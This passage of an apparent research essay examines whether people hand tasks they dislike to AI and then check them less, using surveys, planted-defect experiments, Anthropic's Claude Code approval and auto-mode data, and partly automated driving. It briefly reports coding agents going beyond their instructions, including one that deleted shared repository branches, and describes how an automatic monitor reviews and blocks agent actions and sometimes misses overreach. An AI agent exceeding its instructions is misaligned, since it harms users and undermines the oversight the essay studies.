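Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration each task would need, a question Ghia and colleagues later adapted, and had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought technically necessary on 47.5% of tasks. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, and workers wanted less on the remaining quarter. The disagreement was often greatest in occupations where the experts thought AI could do most tasks entirely on its own.

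Some differences between occupations fit the idea that people protect the work they identify with. Editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly said that human involvement was essential. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17.1% of tasks, and several said they would welcome AI for organising their work but not for creating it. But of the workers who voiced fears or other negative feelings about AI, 45.0% mentioned its accuracy or reliability, while 16.3% mentioned its lack of human qualities. One worker who wanted an AI research assistant planned to review every answer "because we cannot rely on its accuracy". That reason for checking will weaken as AI becomes more accurate, whether or not the worker enjoys research.

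Workers may also have asked for more involvement because they know about problems in their jobs that AI researchers can't see, or because they want to protect those jobs. If the experts were right, some of the checking that workers want to keep would catch few errors, so losing it would do little harm. But the experts gave their ratings in early 2025, and they rated what AI could do, not how often human checking would help.

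Workers may not decide which tasks are automated, even when they clearly want to be rid of one. Shao and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.17) between what workers wanted to automate and what experts thought AI could do. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same 202 workers and 171 tasks as Ghia and colleagues, and estimated from patents which tasks AI was most likely to affect. Workers associated these tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom more than they did the less exposed tasks. An employer that automates the tasks AI does best may therefore take away work that people enjoy and leave them with some of their chores. D would then be high for both kinds of task, whatever the workers prefer.

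### Wishes and conduct

Even when people choose for themselves, what they do can differ from what they say they want. Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025), in *AI Where It Matters*, asked 860 software developers at Microsoft about tasks such as coding, testing and documentation. The more developers identified with a task, the less open they were to AI support for it, but the more they reported using AI on it. A forecast of use based on their wishes alone would therefore have been misleading. Both effects were small. A rise of one standard deviation in identification went with a fall of 0.09 standard deviations in openness and a rise of 0.15 in use. Almost all the developers (97.0%) identified with coding, compared with 31.4% for documentation.

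The developers' comments suggest an explanation. Many kept the decisions for themselves and gave AI the tedious steps within work they liked, such as standard code "which I know how to write, but I don't want to write". They resemble the imagined bakers who would let a machine knead the dough. So delegation can be common within an identity task, and checking matters there too.

Developers also used AI more on tasks they felt accountable for. They insisted on reviewing this work, and one refused to leave the final code review to AI because "my approval puts my name on it". A person can feel that way about a chore too, if they would be blamed for a mistake.

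Interviews with people in other occupations also hint at a gap between wishes and conduct. Anthropic (2025), in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, had its AI model Claude interview 1,000 people from a general sample of occupations. They tended to want to keep the tasks that defined their professional identity and delegate routine ones. Of these people, 65% described AI's main role in their work as helping them with tasks and 35% described it as doing tasks for them. When the company analysed actual conversations with Claude, it classified 47% as the first kind and 49% as the second. (In the same project, all 125 of the creative professionals it interviewed wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions.)

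The 35% is a share of people and the 49% is a share of uses, so the two figures could differ even if people describe their use accurately. If everyone used AI to do 40% of their tasks outright and to help with the other 60%, nobody would say its main role was doing tasks for them, yet 40% of uses would be tasks done outright. Anthropic lists other possible explanations for the gap, including differences between the two samples and the chance that people rework Claude's answers after the chat ends. That last possibility matters for oversight because usage logs can record a handover but miss the checking that follows it.

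Anthropic (2025) also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. They estimated that 44% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. The survey gives no comparable figure for their work as a whole, so it's hard to tell whether they were more likely to use Claude for chores than for other tasks. They also said that 27% of their work with Claude wouldn't have been done without it, so that part doesn't count as delegation in the sense used here.

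Interviews with 53 of them give clearer evidence that boredom influences delegation. One said that the more excited they were about a task, the less likely they were to use Claude. But engineers also tended to delegate tasks that were low-stakes, self-contained or easy to verify. If people start by handing over tasks they can check quickly, then tasks with a high D may also have a high c, at least to begin with. That would be the opposite of what the claim about chores predicts. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, though they may have differed on whether full delegation allows for a light check.

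The engineers generally said they kept high-level design and decisions that required taste for themselves, but this was changing. Design and planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9% of the company's use of Claude Code, its coding agent, between February and August 2025. One engineer had believed they really enjoyed writing code, but found that "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code", which made the task closer to a chore for them. Others missed writing code themselves. All of them worked for the company that makes Claude and their answers weren't anonymous, so they were probably more willing than most engineers to hand over work, or at least to say they did.

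Experiments can more directly compare what people say they would do with what they actually do. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,691 participants and very simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. One group said whether they would rather do each task alone or with AI, and chose AI for 33% of tasks. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available just below the answer box, and used it for 47%. For the easier versions of the tasks, the first group chose AI 20% of the time and the second used it 38% of the time.

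The participants also expected the chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved only 7.5. On the easier tasks it slowed them by about ten seconds, mostly because of the time it took to write a prompt. In the cost model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, these people underestimated C_a, the cost of using the AI, and so delegated work they could have done faster themselves.

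People didn't correct the mistake with experience. Those who had to use AI for the first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later ones, compared with 27.7% among those who had done the first two alone. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, though that may be partly because people who like automation try it sooner. Habit could therefore raise D for any kind of work, including work people would have said they wanted to keep.

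These experiments are limited evidence of how people delegate in real life. They compared different groups of people, so they can't show that any one person misjudged their own behaviour, and paid participants in an online study may want to finish quickly. The researchers also counted anyone who sent the chatbot even one message as having used it, including some who did the task themselves and used AI only to check their answer.

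### How large the difference is

The evidence supports the first step of the claim, that people are more willing to hand over tasks to AI when they find them pointless or don't enjoy them. Most of this evidence is correlational, but Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*. Their 800 participants played managers who assigned projects to either an AI system or a human worker. For each project, participants saw how accurate the AI and the worker would be and how much the worker would enjoy it, and the researchers varied these independently.

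On average, about 3.5 points of enjoyment made up for one point of accuracy. If the AI was ten points more accurate, managers were as likely to choose the worker as the AI when the worker enjoyed the project by about 35 points, on a scale that went up to 100. Dislike counted for more than enjoyment, since 3.0 points of dislike matched a point of accuracy, compared with 4.1 points of enjoyment. This suggests that people are somewhat more eager to relieve others of a chore than to let them keep a pleasant task.

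It took 3.0 points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy when a project was of low importance, and 6.1 points when it was of high importance. Enjoyment should therefore influence delegation more when mistakes matter less. But the managers were choosing for someone else, and people may give more weight to their own boredom than to a stranger's.

In this experiment, a one-point difference in accuracy mattered more than a one-point difference in enjoyment. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, trust had about six times the effect of worry about fulfilment. The two ratios measure different things, but both suggest that people will often keep a chore they don't trust AI to do, and may hand over a task they like if AI does it better.

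The survey also allows a rough estimate of D. If we treat the scale from 0 to 4 as the share of a task that people would hand over, the average is 60% for travel and 48% for creative work. D would then be 1.25 times as high for travel as for creative work, within the range of 1.2 to 1.4 found in Leung and colleagues' product experiments. If people effectively checked half of the creative work they delegated, U would be 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24. For U to be twice as high for travel, they would have to effectively check only 20% of the travel tasks they delegated, because 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48.

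## What happens to checking after the handover

Surveys record how closely people expect to check an AI's work, which may differ from how closely they actually check it. Coding agents provide better evidence, because they stop to ask for permission and their makers can count the answers. Coding is also a hard case for the claim about chores, since many people who delegate it enjoy doing it. Almost all the Microsoft developers in the survey by Choudhuri and colleagues identified with coding, so if checking drops sharply in coding, dislike of the task can't be the whole explanation.

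### What happens at an approval prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it originally asked for approval before each of these actions. Many are harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, but some can do damage. The company's incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. A user who reads the prompt can refuse a harmful action before it runs. Users can also tell the agent not to ask again about a kind of command, or switch the prompts off. The agent can present a plan for a job and ask the user to approve that as well.

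In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of the prompts for individual actions but rejected 39% of plans. The 97% doesn't prove that users were careless, because someone who read every line and made no mistakes would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. Researchers would have to plant dangerous commands to learn whether users notice them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

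To apply the formula U = D × (1 − c) to these numbers, we can treat each command as a small task. The agent runs every command, so D is 1, and with c at 0.136, U is 0.864. Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. U therefore rises from about 0.83 to about 0.95 over a long session, even though a person still answers every prompt.

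Keeping a person in addition to the automatic check would have added very little. The check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and testers stopped only 6 of those. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the check alone.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad command could not have harmed anything they cared about. They were also paid for the work, and some may have just wanted to finish. Both would make them less careful than a developer whose own database was at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. The catch rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

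The decline over a session is less certain than the average. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quick to approve things from the start.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Drudgery seems at first to explain the difference between commands and plans. Reading commands is dull, while a plan covers what to build and how, which many developers see as the most important part of their job. In line with this, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. If people care about the plan and not the commands, the drudgery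 hypothesis predicts that they will read the plan carefully and approve the commands with little checking.

But the rejection rate also depends on how often something deserves rejection, and a plan contains many decisions. Suppose each decision in a plan has the same 3% chance of drawing an objection as a single command. A plan with 16 independent decisions would then have a 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, chance of containing at least one objectionable decision. Users who checked plans and commands equally carefully would therefore produce the entire gap. The number 16 was chosen to match the gap, but a plan for a sizeable piece of software could easily contain that many decisions.

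Plans are also rarer than the prompts, which Anthropic says present developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Few people can read the eightieth command of the afternoon as carefully as they would read a single plan, whether or not they enjoy programming.

Some rejections are about taste. A developer may turn down a sound plan because she would rather use a different library or build the login page first. Plans exist partly to bring out such preferences. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code stops on its own, the most common reason is to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounts for 35% of those stops. A user could reject four plans in ten over style and still approve one that would expose customers' passwords.

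So the 39% isn't a catch rate, and we don't know c for plans. A fair comparison would plant serious flaws in plans as well as commands and count how many people notice each kind.

The tester study helps a little in choosing between the explanations, because a tester presumably likes programming about as much after the fiftieth prompt as after the fifth. If the decline from 17% to 5% is real, its likely causes are trust, which grows as one harmless command follows another, and boredom with the prompts themselves. Trust would fit the stakes-and-trust hypothesis, and boredom would fit the idea that checking is itself a chore, but both could arise even if the tester doesn't find programming tedious.

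### Automatic review becomes the default

Many users had stopped answering prompts before Anthropic changed anything. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

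The company's alternative, auto mode, has a second AI model review actions in place of the user. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, since users can inspect and undo the edits later. The second model reviews everything else, including most commands and any contact with outside services. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it with excuses. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route, but after three in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

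Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, although people who had already chosen another setting could keep it. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. The company removed human checking of individual actions on purpose, on the ground that a machine did it better, so this was not a case of checking fading away.

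Besides the tester study, Anthropic cites real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

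The case for the switch is strong if it replaces someone clicking through prompts, but weaker if it replaces careful review. The commands in the tester study were clearly dangerous. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the automatic check missed 17%, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Some of those cases became known because an employee had refused the action. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends that they personally inspect high-stakes changes to live systems.

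The new default applies to all programmers, whether they love the work or want to be rid of it. Anthropic made the change because people rarely caught anything at the prompts, the prompts slowed them down, and a better check was available. All three could also be true of work that people identify with. The change removed one layer of human checking, but users still decide whether to approve a plan and whether to accept the finished code.

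### What experienced users do instead

Habits were already shifting before the default changed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* covers data from late 2025 to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the agent's next stop.

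Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. A beginner who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The company considers the experienced user's approach active monitoring and argues against rules that require people to approve every action.

Some of the evidence supports that view. Beginners start with the prompts on because of the default, so part of the rise in automatic approval is just people choosing the settings they prefer. People who know their subject also seem to get more from fewer interventions. According to Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, an instruction from an expert sets off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Experts therefore look in less often per action. But when a session ran into trouble, it still ended in verified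 success 15% of the time for experts and 4% for novices. (An AI model judged both the expertise and the outcome from the transcripts, and one sign of expertise was what the user asked the agent to verify.)

Not all interruptions are checks, though. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step alone. If the 32% applies to users at every level of experience, interruptions to give context or corrections rose from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%, but users still let the large majority of turns pass without interrupting. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would call for more interruptions even if people paid no more attention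 than before.

We can estimate how much checking is lost when people turn off the prompts. Suppose users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when they approve by hand, like the paid testers, and none when approval is automatic. If 20% of sessions use automatic approval, the share caught, c, is 0.8 × 0.136, or 0.109. If 40% do, c is 0.6 × 0.136, or 0.082, and the share missed, U, rises only from 0.891 to 0.918. Users catch so few dangerous commands at the prompts that even a modest gain from watching and interrupting could make up for the loss.

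The two methods don't catch the same mistakes, however. A user who sees an agent building the wrong feature can interrupt it after five minutes and lose only five minutes' work, but interrupting an agent just after it deletes a customer database is too late. Such actions seem to be uncommon. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible. For these, requiring approval first can prevent damage that watching would catch too late, provided that the person reads the request.

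Human involvement can also fall as the work gets harder. On the same interface, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. One reason for the difference is that people don't have time to approve every step of a job with thousands of steps.

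None of these records shows what share of errors experienced users catch. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start. The rise in automatic approval is clearly a loss of one kind of checking, but whether oversight has eroded overall depends on how many serious errors the interruptions and later reviews catch. Measuring that would require planting errors deliberately.

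### When people check and still miss the error

Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors, and their study shows where checking goes wrong. Of the reasons their 12 interviewees gave for checking less, only lack of interest in the task directly supports the drudgery hypothesis. The quotations in the paper illustrate the other reasons, which were haste, low stakes and trust in the AI.

Some interviewees knew they were checking less carefully, and one called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. But another said that when they were really busy, they might not notice they had stopped thinking. One person scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Even people who kept interacting with the agent weren't necessarily paying attention, because a long exchange could consist of little more than "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had failed.

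All 36 participants had at least basic Python skills. Each had two tasks in which the agent's code was correct, two in which it had a silent defect and two in which it had a visible one. The visible defects came with a comment explaining the problem and made the code fail a test, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They had to pass the test before moving on, so they had little choice but to deal with the visible defects.

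They caught 39% of silent defects (28 of 71). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident after a miss as after a success, so an employer who asked them whether their work was correct would have learned almost nothing.

The catch rate varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed the code that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed the code that merged two gym classes when one began at the exact moment the other ended. That is a large difference even with so few people per task. The tasks were all small pieces of the same kind of programming, and people had no obvious reason to identify with one more than another. How easy an error is to notice can therefore change the catch rate a great deal, even when people feel the same about the work.

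Most failures happened after people had started to check. In 23 of the 71 cases their checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own code. In 40 they examined a risk that was relevant to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five cases they had the evidence but didn't see what it meant, and in four others they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

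People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the task not typing, which suggests that they were reading or thinking. People's general ratings of their own thoroughness were a poor guide to who checked well, but when people felt they had been more thorough than usual, they were more likely to have caught the defect.

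Skill seemed to help too. Beginners caught 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no clear difference. If people tend to be better at the work they identify with, they might catch more errors in it because they know more, even if they don't check more often.

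After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the second round, their catch rate rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. About 91% of participants checked in each round, but in the second their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better. The researchers can't rule out that practice caused some of the improvement.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits one interviewee's remark that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". If alertness fades that quickly, people may be least careful with machines that rarely fail, which are also the ones they have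 most reason to trust.

### How researchers verify AI-written code

Unlike the participants in that experiment, scientists who write code for their own research often have no task brief or compulsory test. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 written accounts, each about one occasion when a researcher used AI for programming. Nearly all the accounts came from the United States, and most came from universities.

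Just over half of the accounts (52.8%) mentioned running the code, 22.5% mentioned inspecting the output, and 19.4% mentioned reading the code. Automated tests appeared in 2.8% and review by another person in 2.0%. The true rates are probably higher, because the accounts include only the checks that people thought worth mentioning. Even so, the person who asked for the code was usually the only one who judged it.

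The checks differed by task:

| Task | Accounts | Running the code was the only check | More than one kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 88 | 35% | 38% |
| Data handling | 121 | 21% | About half |
| Statistical analysis | 55 | 13% | 51% |
| Mathematical or scientific computing | 59 | 12% | 58% |

This is roughly the order the drudgery hypothesis would predict, if researchers care more about their equations than about error messages and badly formatted files. But the survey didn't ask how they felt about each task, and debugging has a simpler explanation. After trying to fix an error, a person can run the code and see whether the error message has gone. Much of the result is visible with a chart, too. More than half of the 100 accounts about charts mentioned looking at them, and one researcher said of such output, "I probably accept it immediately."

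Data handling is more worrying. Merging two tables is tedious, and code that drops a hundred patients from a study can run without an error message. In about a fifth of these accounts, the researcher's only check was to run the code. Other researchers did much better. One created two small files for which the right answer was obvious and ran the code on those first, which takes little effort and can expose this kind of error.

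Researchers' confidence in their ability to evaluate the output was almost unrelated to how many kinds of check they reported (r = .05). It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI (r = .33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (r = .30). O'Brien and colleagues also found no clear link between programming experience and the choice of checks, although skill did affect how well participants in the experiment caught defects. Experienced researchers may use the same checks more skilfully, which a list of methods wouldn't show.

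The accounts date from July and August 2025, and most describe ChatGPT rather than an agent that runs code by itself. Researchers using ChatGPT often had to copy the code and run it themselves, so they had to at least glance at the result. One of them said that the longer and more complicated a piece of work became, "the less I read it".

### What office surveys can add

There is much less evidence about office work in general. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. The school's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy.

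That figure is a share of people, while c concerns the work they delegate. If the 66% skipped the check one time in ten and everyone used AI equally often, only 6.6% of outputs would go unchecked. If they skipped it every time, 66% would. The remaining 34% may not be effective checkers, since nearly all the programmers who missed silent defects had done some checking. The overall figure also combines tasks as different as meeting invitations and contracts, so it can't show whether checking declines first on chores.

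In a smaller study, *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people, mostly researchers and students, spent about 15 minutes using a tool that helps to write literature reviews. The tool would not continue until the user had approved the search strategy, the selection of papers and the final report. Afterwards, 35% rated their trust in the AI's summaries without additional human checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. The average rating was 3.02, the lowest for any of the favourable statements about the tool.

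These answers describe trust after a short trial, and the study didn't measure whether people used the compulsory approvals to look for mistakes. People who trusted unchecked summaries more also expected the tool to save them more time (ρ = 0.30). Checking a literature review means going back to the papers, which takes hours, so anyone who doesn't plan to check has good reason to expect to finish sooner. The prospect of saving time could also make people want to trust the tool.

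## Driving: who hands over, and who keeps watching the road

A driver whose car steers itself has to check it constantly, because a mistake can cause a crash within seconds, whereas a programmer can inspect an agent's work an hour after it finishes. Driving is also a good test of the claim about chores, since it is a hobby for some people, a commute for others, and often both for the same person. People who identify with driving are more likely to own a car with a manual gearbox, but an automatic gearbox needs no supervision, so that choice only shows who hands over. With automated steering, researchers can also study who keeps watching.

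### Cars that need a supervisor and cars that don't

Partly automated cars stay in their lane at a speed the driver sets, and slow down for traffic ahead. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Engineers call these systems Level 2. They include Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which requires supervision despite its name. Adaptive cruise control, at Level 1, manages only speed and distance from the car ahead, while the driver steers.

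Level 3 cars drive themselves under certain conditions, but the person at the wheel must be ready to take over when the car signals. A driverless car, such as a robotaxi, needs nobody at the wheel.

For a Level 2 car, D is the share of driving that people do with the system on, and c is the share of the system's serious errors that they would catch in time. A passenger in a driverless car isn't expected to catch any.

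### Keen drivers are slightly less willing

The largest survey on this question supports the first step of the claim, though the effect is small. In *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles*, Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019) asked 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries how they felt about riding in self-driving cars and sharing the road with them. In every country, people who enjoyed driving more had less favourable views. Enjoyment and views were both measured on five-point scales, and each extra point of enjoyment went with a view 0.09 to 0.17 points less favourable, after adjusting for age, gender, driving habits and attitudes to technology. Someone who loved driving would score about 0.4 to 0.7 points lower than someone who got no pleasure from it. The correlation across all the countries was −.17, so enjoyment explained about 3% of the variation in people's views.

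A survey of 1,484 American drivers seems to contradict this. Raue, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Feelings While Driving Regular Cars*, found that people who typically felt excited, proud or enthusiastic at the wheel were more interested in using a self-driving car (r = .28). The association disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors, but these included trust in the technology and its perceived benefits, and enjoying driving may increase interest by increasing both.

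The two surveys may have measured different kinds of enjoyment. Americans who enjoyed driving more tended to have more experience with driver-assistance technology (r = .46), while among the Europeans, enjoyment was almost unrelated to having or wanting such technology (r = .02). The American questions may have picked out general car and gadget enthusiasts. Raue and colleagues also found, as the drudgery hypothesis predicts, that people who felt nervous, irritable or upset while driving were more interested in handing over the driving. The effect was small, since each extra point of bad feeling went with only 0.08 points more interest on a five-point scale.

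Both surveys measured enjoyment rather than identity. *This is not me!* (Wang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) is closer to the theory of Leung and colleagues. It drew on interviews with 353 licensed drivers in Singapore and found that people who expressed their identity through driving tended to avoid automated driving technology.

People may also enjoy the automation itself. The literature review in *Urban Mobility in the Age of Automation* (2023) cites several studies in which pleasure in driving lowered acceptance of automated cars, and others in which pleasure in using the technology raised it. In *On-Road vehicle study of the experience of automated driving*, people with no experience of such systems drove a Tesla on a US freeway and found it more enjoyable and less stressful with the automation on. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous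 vehicles*, found that acceptance of Level 3 cars in 17 countries depended mainly on whether people saw the cars as useful, socially supported and enjoyable. A keen driver who tries the automation may therefore use it more than her survey answers suggest.

### Where drivers switch the automation on

If people hand over chores first, they should use automation most in traffic jams, and many say they would. In *Mixed Feelings Among German Drivers About Automated Driving* (2018), a survey by the car parts supplier Continental, about two thirds of drivers said they would prefer to let the car drive through stressful jams or narrow roadworks. In *To Drive or Not to Drive*, people who tried a partly automated car on public roads in California also thought it would be most useful in congestion.

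Owners reported something different in a 2018 survey of drivers in China, Germany, Spain and the US (Karlsson and Novakazi, 2023, *Drivers' usage of driving automation systems in different contexts*). Of the 159 with a Level 2 system, 69% said they used it always or most of the time on motorways, compared with slightly more than half in dense traffic. Their use didn't differ reliably between dense and lighter traffic. Of the 549 drivers with adaptive cruise control, more than 40% said they never used it in dense traffic, and about 30% never used it in lighter traffic.

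One reason may be that these systems work best on motorways. Drivers may want to hand over the driving more in a traffic jam than on an empty motorway but trust the car less in the jam, just as trust mattered more than fulfilment in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues. Karlsson and Novakazi didn't ask separately about commuting and driving for pleasure, so we can't tell from their results whether the same person would hand over the first and keep the second.

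More than 60% of the Level 2 owners used the system always or most of the time when driving was monotonous, and a similar share did so when they were tired. This fits the idea that people hand over driving when it becomes a chore. But a tired driver on a dull road is in a poor position to supervise the system, so D could rise while c falls, even for someone who loves driving when she is alert and the road is interesting.

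### What cameras recorded over four weeks

To see what drivers do once the car is steering, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent volunteers near Boston a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The volunteers could use adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist whenever they liked. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed video of 29 of them on motorways and similar roads. It measured how much of the time they were handling a phone, using the car's screen or controls, eating, grooming, reaching for something or reading. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups.

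| Group | Share of driving with Pilot Assist on | Time distracted without automation, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 7% | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 5.7%, then 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 10% | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 7.4%, then 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 35% | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they were watching an unfamiliar system. Within two weeks, distraction with Pilot Assist had more than tripled. Group A drivers also had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist, compared with 0.5% before, although the system required them to hold it.

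The tripling looks less dramatic when compared with ordinary driving. In the last two weeks, group A was distracted 18.8% of the time with Pilot Assist and 16.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Group B's increase is statistically significant, but the group used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in those weeks, so its 24.7% amounts to roughly nine minutes of distraction, which one or two people's habits could explain. Drivers in all three groups also used the automation less in the second half of the trial. If cautious drivers stopped using it, those who continued may have been more trusting from the start.

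Group C fits the claim about chores best, because it handed over the most driving and was also the most distracted. To apply the formula, we can treat distracted time as a rough stand-in for unchecked time. Drivers in group C were distracted while using Pilot Assist for about 11% of all their time on these roads, compared with about 0.8% in group A. The figure for group C is around 14 times as high because these drivers used Pilot Assist almost five times as much and were distracted for about three times as large a share of the time it was on.

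But the researchers recruited people who drove a lot on motorways for group C, and their training stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups' training stressed its limits. Group C was also somewhat more distracted than the others when driving without automation. Any of these differences, or the newer software, could explain why group C used Pilot Assist more and paid less attention.

Distraction doesn't measure c directly, because a driver may notice a lorry braking while eating a sandwich, or miss it while daydreaming with both hands on the wheel. An experiment that Reagan and colleagues cite comes closer to a test with seeded errors. Drivers who were busy with something else failed to recover when the automation unexpectedly went wrong, despite instructions to watch for such a failure.

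More distraction does not necessarily mean more crashes, because reading a text message should be safer in a car that keeps its lane than in one that drifts. Reagan and colleagues consider it unclear whether people are safer with partial automation or without it.

### Does loving driving keep people attentive?

None of the studies of drivers' attention discussed here reports whether people who enjoy driving, or identify with it, supervise the automation better. The closest evidence is from the survey by Raue and colleagues, in which people who typically felt attentive and alert while driving were slightly less interested in self-driving cars (r = −.08). If they also use partial automation less, its users would be slightly less attentive than the average driver, but the correlation is too weak for this to matter much.

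The field trial offers some indirect evidence about the three explanations for falling attention. Distraction in groups A and B changed within two weeks. The drivers' trust in the car could have changed that fast, but their feelings about driving probably didn't. This favours the stakes-and-trust hypothesis, although it doesn't explain why group C was so distracted from the beginning, unless its training had already persuaded people to trust the system.

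Monotony seems to matter too. Reagan and colleagues describe another study in which people drove partly automated cars on the same motorways before and after six weeks of practice. Practice lowered their mental workload when they used the automation, but only on the simpler motorway. A lower workload leaves drivers more able to use a phone, though it isn't the same as inattention.

Having something to do may help drivers stay attentive, since a driver who is still steering has to look at the road even when it is boring. Adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver, produced smaller and less consistent changes in distraction than Pilot Assist. In the last two weeks, group A was distracted 9.8% of the time with adaptive cruise control and 16.8% without any automation. Group C showed almost no difference, while group B was more distracted with adaptive cruise control (16.3%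 against 9.6%).

This evidence points more towards trust and monotony than towards dislike of driving, but it doesn't rule out a role for identity. In a better test, researchers would ask people how far they agree with a statement such as "I am really into driving", lend them all the same car, and compare their attention on the same roads with the automation on and off. They would also have to require everyone to use the automation on some trips, because the keenest drivers might otherwise switch it on only in jams, and their attention there would be a poor guide to how they supervise it on an open road.

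### Drivers learn how to answer the reminders

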